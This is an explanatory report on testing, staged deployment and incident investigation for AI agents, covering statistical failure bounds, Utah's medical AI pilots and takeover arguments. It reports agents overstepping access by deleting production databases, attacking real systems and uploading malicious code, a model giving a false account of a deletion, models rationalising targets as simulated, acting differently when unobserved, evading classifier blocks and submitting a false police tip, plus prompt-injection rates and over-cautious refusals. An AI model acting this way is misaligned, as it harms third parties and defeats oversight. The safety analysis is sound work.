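Tests can also make an agent look much worse than the product customers will use. Developers often test research models with a short, generic prompt and few safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions of a public product. OpenAI's report names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. The Codex instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

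The comparison changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference. It also doesn't mean that the model itself became safer. Anyone who runs the same model with a bare harness loses the benefit, and Anthropic is building controls to stop its own employees from doing this by accident.

A much lower rate is also harder to measure. If a model oversteps in 30% of runs with a bare harness, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.3%, and a developer would need about 1,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

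A developer should therefore test the system in both the production harness and a bare one. Testing in the production harness gives the better estimate of what customers will experience, and comparing the results shows how much depends on that harness staying in place.

### What a clean or bad result justifies

If a system has no failures in 150 independent runs of a scenario, its failure rate in that scenario is below about 2%, with 95% confidence. At a 2% failure rate, an agent that met the same situation 10,000 times a month would still fail about 200 times. The 2% bound applies only to the model, tools and harness that the developer tested.

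A clean result is stronger evidence if a model known to misbehave fails the same test, as Anthropic's reward-hacking variant did. It is also stronger if the agent stays within scope when the tester varies the signs that its surroundings are real. A clean result with that support can justify a more realistic test or limited access. If the agent plainly recognised the test, a clean result shows little more than that it can behave well when it thinks someone is checking.

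One bad run shows that the agent will sometimes take the action under the test conditions. That justifies withholding the access, or blocking the action outside the model, while the developer investigates. A single run doesn't show how often the agent would do the same in ordinary use, particularly if the test used an impossible task, a bare harness or an auditor trying to provoke it.

The developer should still count a bad result if the agent correctly called its surroundings a simulation, since Mythos 5 gave the same reason when it was wrong. If the agent fails only with the bare harness, the developer may release it with the production harness, provided nobody can run it with the new access any other way. After any fix, the developer should test the agent on new scenarios as well as the one it failed, because a change to its instructions or training may have corrected only that case.

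## Granting access in stages, and what stages cannot show

After a system passes its tests, the developer can use staged deployment, adding users, tools or permissions one step at a time and setting a condition to meet before each step. The early stages limit the damage a failure can do and provide evidence from real use, which tests can only imitate.

### What to widen first

A sensible order starts with actions that are easy to undo. An agent reads before it writes, proposes changes before it makes them, and edits records that someone can restore before it deletes anything permanently. It works for a few people who have agreed to take part before it works for many.

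The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar approach for the state's trials of medical AI. The office is less willing to allow a trial when the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse.

Even read-only access can be unsafe as a first stage. PocketOS's agent got the token it used to delete the production database by reading a single file. Before the first stage, a company should remove credentials from everything the agent can read. While the agent has access to private data, the company should also not let it use email or other channels that send information out.

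It helps to change one thing at a time. If a company adds a tool, doubles the number of users and installs a new model in the same week, it will struggle to tell which change caused a failure.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

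(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tasks with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
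| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The bound is not an estimate of the true failure rate. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, a system's true rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 2,000, and the record isn't enough to tell which.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A developer who sees one failure in 3,000 tasks can claim only that the rate is below 0.16%, and would need about 4,700 tasks in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

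### When the count restarts

The bound covers only the actions the system could take during the count. When a company adds a tool, the number of trials, n, is zero for that tool, so 3/n gives no bound for it, however long the earlier record is.

A company should therefore count the occasions when the agent could have misused the new access, which may be far fewer than its tasks. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks but has a use for its database credential in only 60, the bound for those situations is 3/60, or 5%.

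Utah changed one of its trials in this way. Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions, could originally apply to leave its first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications, and each group advances separately. Under the old rule, a long record with blood pressure tablets could have counted towards looser supervision of antidepressants.

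The count should also restart when the developer changes the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals to renew overly cautious. Co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. A looser system would approve cases that the earlier one refused, and reviewers would have no earlier approvals of those cases to check.

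Evidence about the old actions is still useful after a new tool is added, but it is weaker. Pan and colleagues found that merely adding tool descriptions made small models refuse fewer harmful requests, so a new tool can change how an agent uses its existing tools. Repeating a sample of the earlier tests would reveal any large change like this.

### Why runs of one model are not independent

The 3/n bound assumes that each trial gives fresh information. A thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots, unlike a thousand doctors, whose blind spots differ. If the model misreads a particular kind of form, it may do so in every run.

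Tests often make this worse by reusing a few situations. Suppose a developer builds 3,000 tasks from 30 templates, with 100 variations of each. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such groups:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 tasks provide about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%. If every variation of a template gives the same result, the developer effectively has only 30 independent trials.

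Agents can also affect one another. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after sharing messages, so it would be a mistake to treat each agent's choice as independent.

Shared weaknesses can also make failures cluster after release. An average of one failure in 10,000 tasks could mean a few failures every day, or none for months and then thousands in an afternoon when a popular website changes its layout. A small first stage does little to reveal the second pattern, so even a system with a good record needs limits on how many actions it can take before someone checks.

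### Setting the conditions

A company should write down the conditions before a stage begins, because it will face pressure to relax them once people depend on the system. Here is one possible plan for a coding agent that will receive a database credential. The counts in the first four rows correspond to bounds of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.01%, if the trials are independent.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks | Condition for moving on |
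|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a copy of the database without real personal details | A monitor checks every session | 300 tasks with no attempt to exceed the scope |
| 2 | Propose changes to live records | An engineer approves each change | 600 proposals, none of them seriously harmful |
| 3 | Change records for 20 customers who have agreed | An engineer reviews every change within a day | 3,000 changes with no serious harm, and a successful practice restoration |
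| 4 | Change records for all customers | A monitor checks every change and an engineer reviews a sample | 30,000 changes with no serious harm |
| 5 | Request deletions, which take effect after 48 hours | An engineer can cancel any deletion | None, since immediate deletion stays with people |

A numerical threshold alone is easy to game. Suppose a system must complete 300 tasks in a row without a failure, and the company restarts the count whenever the system fails. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The company should record every failed attempt, and identify and fix the cause before trying again.

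Conditions can also discourage an agent from asking for help. Utah requires companies to treat a handoff to a person as the system working correctly, and it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing from fewer handoffs. Without such a rule, a developer could improve an agent's score by making it less cautious.

The Utah office says its pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. But some harms take weeks to appear, and a minimum length for each stage allows time for them to show up.

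An approval should also expire. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions.

### Going back

Every stage needs a rule for returning to the previous one. In Utah, companies must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. Once a company reports one, the system stops making independent decisions and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

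This works only if enough reviewers are available. A company might have two physicians check 100 prescriptions in advance, then grow to 10,000 a month and dismiss its reviewers. It would then have to turn patients away or stop the service.

Withdrawing an agent's credential does not undo what the agent has already done with it. The agent may have copied another key, created an account, scheduled a job or left notes that a later agent could follow. AISI's agents reused accounts from earlier runs. A company should replace every key the agent could have read, close the accounts it created, cancel its scheduled jobs and inspect its memory. Practising these steps at an early stage shows how long they take.

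Some steps can't be undone. A developer can switch off a model running on its own servers, but can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions to adults. The system can choose only from approved skin treatments. It must block or hand over certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

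ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
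- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also requires that it miss none of the "hard stops", the rules that exclude unsuitable patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final sample as weekly, but it is monthly in both the state's rules and the company's description.

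These numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Most of the reassurance comes from the choice of treatments, because acne creams rarely cause serious harm whoever prescribes them.

The agreement test is also loose with only 100 cases. A system whose true agreement rate was 92% would still reach 95 out of 100 about 18% of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so the threshold is slightly below the rate the company says it has achieved.

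In the last stage, each error that nobody notices has a 10% chance of being in the sample. About 29 such errors would have to occur for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Another Utah pilot raises the required agreement rate as supervision loosens. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health's system needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewal requests, which a clinician checks in advance. It then needs 99% on the next 1,000, which a clinician checks afterwards.

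Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its system recommended. In 97% of cases, the first physician or a second one considered the renewal appropriate, so part of the disagreement was between doctors. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. However, outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate attack, which a record of ordinary patients would be unlikely to reveal.

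The Doctronic pilot started less carefully. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. The office has since formed a working group with the board.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

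### Browsers, restricted models and driverless cars

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying customers a browser extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was indirect prompt injection, in which web pages or emails contain hidden instructions to the model. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time in tests without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The extension asked for confirmation before purchases and other risky actions and blocked financial sites. Anthropic looked for testers whose browsers did not give access to anything sensitive.

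The company later opened the extension to all customers on its Max plan. By then, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* put the success rate at about 1%, against an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each environment. The two tests were different, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% is not an exact measure of progress. Anthropic says that 1% is still a meaningful risk. If 1,000 users each met one attack of this strength, about 10 attacks would succeed, and with a million users, about 10,000 would.

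More users also make an agent a more attractive target. Attackers may ignore a preview with 1,000 users and then study the same product once millions depend on it, so the failure rate in the preview may underestimate the rate after wider release. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, expected the whole idea of a browser agent to be "fatally flawed". Developers can use a preview to measure how often known attacks succeed, but not to predict whether someone will invent a better one.

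Anthropic used stages for a different purpose with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company gave about 50 organisations access in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

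These stages did little to show that the model was safe for everyone, but they gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar tool. That time was limited, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also said that general release required safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

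By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with an approved purpose can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization than on tests before release.

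Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a risk in this approach. Because the model was so reliable, employees often gave it more affordances and checked on it less than they had with earlier models. When it did fail, which was rare, some of its actions were more worrying. If a system fails one-tenth as often but each failure does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm is ten times as high. A condition based only on the failure rate would let that system advance to the next stage.

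Driverless taxis have a longer history of staged expansion. Waymo began carrying selected passengers around Phoenix in 2017 with a safety driver in the car. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020, then expanded to other cities. It began taking public passengers on freeways in November 2025. Millions of miles on city streets could not fully prepare it for freeways, because a car in trouble can often stop on a quiet street but not in a freeway lane.

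Even a large fleet takes a long time to show that deaths are rare. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a service would need more than 200 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Injuries and near misses are more common, so they give earlier evidence.

Regulators can also withdraw access, as California did with Waymo's former rival Cruise. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. Because an operator may misrepresent safety information, whoever decides on the next stage needs a way to check its figures.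 Utah's office says it verifies the key figures that companies report.

### The objection that the first real trial may be the last

Cruise's accident badly injured one person, but regulators and engineers could still study it and take the cars off the road. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not do the same after an accident with a sufficiently capable AI system.

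They divide the development of AI into the periods before and after a system becomes able to overpower humanity. People can observe and correct failures in the first period, but a single failure in the second might leave nobody able to correct anything. Yudkowsky (2023) had already made this point in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, saying that people would have to get superhuman intelligence right on the first try.

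This is a problem for staged deployment because a stage is safe only if the system can't cause irrecoverable harm during it. Every safe stage therefore leaves out the options that matter most, which are the ones that could cause such harm. For those options, n is zero, and even millions of clean tasks without them can't bound the probability of misuse. Like the two policies with identical records in the earlier example, a system that would misuse such an option and one that wouldn't could look the same until the option appeared.

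Even if AI improves gradually and each stage is only a small step from the last, people must at some point rely on evidence from systems that could not have destroyed them to judge one that could. A comment in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point in reply to the common response that AI will improve gradually.

Staged deployment depends on someone being left to change course after a failure, so the objection applies less strongly to ordinary decisions. A company might collapse after losing its only copy of a database, but other companies would survive and learn from it. Similarly, a trial may permanently harm one patient and still protect later ones.

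### Replies

One reply is that "before" and "after", like training and deployment, differ in several ways that a developer can vary separately. For example, a developer can give a model real customers but a small spending limit, or real servers but a delay on every deletion. Each of these intermediate conditions tests part of what would otherwise be new on the day of release.

This weakens the idea that release is the decisive moment, but a decisive moment may still exist. A powerful system could cause serious harm during training, especially if no sandbox can contain it. The greatest change may also come from the system itself, when it becomes able to form plans it could not have formed a month earlier, and no change in its official access would mark that moment.

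Another reply is that the risk would be lower if people had time to work with AI at nearly human level before it became clearly superhuman. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay that presents MIRI's case, one commenter thinks three years of such work would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. That is one person's judgement, and another participant doubts that anyone can predict much about this period with confidence. The reasoning is still plausible, because researchers could use those years to study real failures in systems similar to the dangerous ones.

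According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central claim is unproven, and the risk depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. Staged deployment is mainly relevant to the third.

### Where the two sides part

Dangerous options may not arrive gradually. A developer can raise spending limits, speeds and numbers of users in small steps, but a credential usually either works or doesn't, and one credential may open a file containing ten more. The developer can still make that step smaller by starting with a credential for a less important system.

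The sides also disagree about how quickly capability will grow. In the traditional argument, as Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, summarises it, a system improves itself very rapidly and its values change beyond recognition on the way. If that happened, the earlier stages would in effect have tested a different system. If improvement is slow, each stage is better evidence about the next.

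Gradual release works well when serious failures are preceded by minor misbehavior that happens more often. Suppose a system causes a disaster in one task in a million but searches for forbidden credentials in one task in 10,000. Over 30,000 tasks, the developer has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such search and only a 3% chance of a disaster. If the disaster has no warning signs, or nobody looks for them, the 30,000 tasks will probably reveal nothing.

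**Does the system behave the same when it has more to gain?** Yudkowsky and Soares' position is strongest if the answer is no. Suppose a system values what it could get by misusing its access at 100 and the cost of failing in the attempt at 10. If its chance of success is q, misuse pays when

100q > 10(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 9%. A developer might widen the system's access in steps that raise q from 1% to 3% and then 5%, and see perfect behavior each time. At 12% the system would misuse its access, although its values had not changed and the last step was no larger than a cautious developer might take. More trials at 5% would not have helped.

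A system that acts mainly from habit would not have such a threshold. If training had rewarded it for getting around obstacles, it would tend to do so even for small gains, and the early stages would reveal the habit. The decision about access therefore depends partly on which description fits the system better. A clean record would be consistent with either a system that lacks the bad habit or one that is waiting for a better chance.

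### What the 2026 incidents add

The incidents somewhat support gradual release. OpenAI's agents had shown much of the same behavior in training two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Investigators could reconstruct what happened, and Anthropic and AISI changed their procedures afterwards. The agents also broke rules for something as minor as a test result, which looks more like a habit than waiting for a large reward.

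Early warnings help only when someone acts on them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had warnings that they missed or did not act on in time. A plan that relies on early failures as warnings needs people with the time to look for them and the authority to halt the work.

The incidents also show a gap in staged deployment. Nobody had decided to move OpenAI's agents to a stage with internet access, so no condition for entering that stage blocked them. A staged plan covers the affordances that developers grant, but an agent that finds an affordance on its own can skip several stages at once. Developers should therefore plan each stage on the assumption that the agent may reach everything on its list of reachable capabilities.

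The incidents add little to the central dispute. None of these agents had a way to prevent people from investigating them and shutting them down, so their behavior is evidence from before the point that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Some agents tampered with records or disguised their activity, which is a reason not to assume that later failures will be as easy to see. But it doesn't show how a more capable system would behave if it could avoid correction altogether.

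Most companies can avoid relying on this kind of evidence by making the action reversible. They can test deletion in stages if it has a 48-hour delay and a backup the agent can't reach. A developer can't do the same for a system that might disable its own monitoring or copy itself to computers that nobody controls. A clean record at earlier stages doesn't justify giving a system access to those actions, so the developer has to keep them out of reach or find another kind of evidence.

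## Finding out whether new access caused a failure

After an agent does damage, people suspect the access it gained most recently. The damage almost always did require that access, since an agent can't delete a database without a working credential. But another agent might have held the same credential for a year without misusing it, so an investigator also has to find out why this one did. The answer determines what the developer should fix before restoring the access.

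### Five candidate causes

- **An unfamiliar action.** The agent never did anything comparable in training and misjudges the effect.
- **A learned habit.** Training rewarded the agent for getting around obstacles, and the new access gives it another way to do so.
- **A false belief.** The agent takes a production server for a copy, or a real person for a character in an exercise.
- **Unclear authorisation.** The agent understands its situation, but nobody has told it whether it may take the action.
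- **Permissions that are too wide.** The agent makes an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong database, and its credential turns the mistake into a disaster.

Each cause predicts a different result if the investigator reruns the task with one thing changed.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar action | Give the agent practice or accurate documentation | It makes the mistake less often |
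| Learned habit | Replace the forbidden shortcut with a different one | It takes the new shortcut too |
| False belief | Show it clear evidence of the true situation | It stops |
| Unclear authorisation | Tell it what it may and may not do | It stops |
| Permissions too wide | Narrow the credential | It makes the same mistake, but little harm follows |

Training records help show whether an action was a habit or new to the model. OpenAI's agents had used strangers' credentials in May 2026, so that kind of action was not new to them when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

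A failure can have several necessary causes. Suppose an agent gets stuck, searches for a password, finds one that opens everything, and does damage with it. The developer could have prevented all of the damage either by removing the obstacle or by limiting what the password opened, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages.

### Failures in ordinary and internal use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports, citing Lemkin's posts.

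The freeze makes unclear authorisation an unlikely cause, unless the freeze instruction was no longer in the agent's context when it deleted the data. There is better evidence that the agent had excessive permissions. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible".

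SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent explained that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence, because a language model can compose a plausible reason from the conversation without any reliable record of what produced the action. The agent was also wrong about something simpler when it told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback covering database changes, and Masad said the company had backups. The posts don't show whether the agent tended to ignore instructions or had made a single mistake.

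The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 had at least two causes. The agent's search through unrelated files fits a habit of getting around obstacles, and the account-wide token it found gave it far more access than its task needed. Public reports don't establish whether the agent knew that its command would affect production. If it thought it was deleting something in staging, that false belief was also a cause.

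The same persistence can end harmlessly. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, leaving his desk, and returning to find it opening windows in his browsers. He had not asked for browser automation and had been fairly sure the agent couldn't control the mouse or keyboard there. Like PocketOS's agent, it had found an affordance its user didn't know he had provided, but Willison describes no damage. An investigator who studies only accidents will miss cases like this and may underestimate how common this persistence is.

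The false police tip is harder to classify. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site gave no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. It had never reached them, and they then found it in the site's records with a spam label.

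Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". This points to unclear authorisation. Still, most people with the same instructions would know not to invent a sighting in a murder case. The model may also have mistaken the page for a mock-up. Anthropic could test these explanations by repeating the task on a copy of the page, with a sentence added to the instructions forbidding the model to submit forms. If it still submitted the form, the gap in the instructions would not be enough to explain what it did.

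Anthropic attributes most of the actions it disclosed on 9 October to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This explanation fits the cases where models got past a token or fee, or used link shorteners to get around a web tool's limits. It fits the police tip poorly, because Haiku was free to choose another task. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check its classification.

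### Rerunning a model from a chosen point

Anthropic and AISI had full transcripts of their cybersecurity incidents, so they could test explanations by experiment. The method is called resampling:

1. The investigators choose a point in the transcript shortly before a harmful action.
2. They keep everything up to that point but change one piece of evidence, such as a notice about who may use a system.
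3. They have the model continue from there many times. For runs of several steps, another model simulates the replies from outside systems, so nothing real is at risk.
4. A grader, usually also a language model, counts how often the harmful action occurs.
5. They compare this rate with the rate in reruns of the unedited transcript.

The repetition matters because a model's choices are partly random. One rerun in which the model stops shows only that it can stop.

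Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour in response to signs that it lacked authorisation, but hardly at all in response to signs that its target was real. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns with more serious actions, such as changing data or trying to bypass a login, from 21% to 2%, though the model still contacted the company's system in some reruns.

Investigators also paused the run and questioned the model. It said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none, but it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls the attack reckless for this reason, so a clearer prompt would have fixed only part of the problem.

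In the reruns, stronger signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but hardly changed how often it acted, until a line of output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet. This counts against a false belief as the cause, which had seemed the obvious explanation because the model kept calling the internet simulated.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from AISI's incident, where the same model tried to slip malicious code into a real project. A long run produces more text than fits in a model's context window, so the harness periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers edited the summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, adding text indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that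 the model was on the real internet.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The direct prohibition evidently reduced attacks far more than information about who would be hurt.

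Timing may explain why one line of output stopped the upload in Anthropic's experiment while 16 edits had no effect in AISI's. Anthropic's line appeared before the model had committed to the plan, whereas AISI's edits were in a summary that the model read after doing most of the work. Anthropic's reminders of the task's scope also became less effective as Mythos 5 kept working. A single turn of its own after the reminder cut the share of reruns in which it stopped from 90% to 55%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

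The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, which had made it seem the most careful. But when Anthropic reran it from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, so the real name had some influence. When the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time.

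If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same features of the transcript drove each decision about whether to stop, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Whether the models' reasons were sincere

The reruns show what changed the models' behavior. Investigators checked whether the models' reasoning was biased by comparing it with how the same models judged the evidence in other conditions.

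When separate copies of the research model saw the evidence one piece at a time, they judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet. During the incident, the model had interpreted only 31% of it that way. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model only unambiguous signs that the environment was real. The model left the real targets alone, but always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. A drive to finish the task would explain this behavior better than simple confusion.

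Soon after Mythos 5 decided to upload the malicious package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it did so in almost none, even though it had seen more evidence that the systems were real. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that the operators would not read the answer.

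Järviniemi and colleagues examined Mythos 5's arguments about whether the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

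### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic's first account shows the risk of taking a model's stated beliefs at face value. The company began its review on 23 July and reported a week later that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

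Questioning a model does not reliably solve this problem, because its answers depend on how the questions are worded. Examining its internal activity helped only a little. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of those actions, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text gave signs that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers the result inconclusive because the tool can invent content.

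The experiments also cover few incidents. Anthropic studied three in depth, and AISI studied one. A thousand reruns from one point in one transcript would precisely measure how the model behaves there but reveal little about other tasks. Because the reruns begin partway through a transcript, some of the harmful behavior may also be a continuation of what the model had already done.

That last problem is worse when investigators put a newer model into an older model's transcript, because the newer model is continuing a plan it might never have made itself. In AISI's replay of its incident, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all often continued Mythos 5's attack. AISI also ran 100 simulated scenarios in which each model read a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task and had to develop any attack itself. The three newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1%, 0.3% and 0% of those runs,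 respectively, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. The newer models therefore look much more dangerous in the replay than in the scenarios.

The lower figures are hard to interpret too. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement this accounts for. GPT-5.5's 0% is not clear evidence of restraint, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical barriers rather than harm or scope. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did the same. If only a missing account or a blocked connection stops a model, new access could cause a failure.

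### Matching the fix to the cause

| Cause | Suitable fix | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar action | Practice in a copied environment, and approval for the first real uses | A general warning to be careful |
| Learned habit | Repair the training tasks that reward it, and block the action outside the model | Removing only the tool involved in the accident |
| False belief | Accurate prompts and clear labels on real systems | More evidence, if reruns show that the agent explains it away |
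| Unclear authorisation | A stated scope, repeated during the task, and a way to ask or stop | Making the target look more real |
| Permissions too wide | Narrower credentials, delayed deletions and separate production systems | An instruction such as Lemkin's freeze, with the credential left in place |

The same safeguard can work differently depending on the cause of the failure. Anthropic's coding agent has a feature called auto mode, which uses a classifier to check proposed actions and block dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this classifier on the incident transcripts and found that it would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions and 66% of Mythos 5's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because those looked like part of an ordinary exercise. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was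 blocked again. A simple block can therefore be enough to correct a misunderstanding, but containing a habit requires one that withstands repeated attempts.

The developer should narrow permissions first, because this limits the damage before anyone knows the cause. AISI (2026) now applies this principle to its tests, which must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. The developer can then use reruns to choose among the other fixes. If the reruns suggest that a habit caused the failure, the developer should retrain the model and test it with several other tools before restoring the access, since the habit may not depend on the credential that exposed it.
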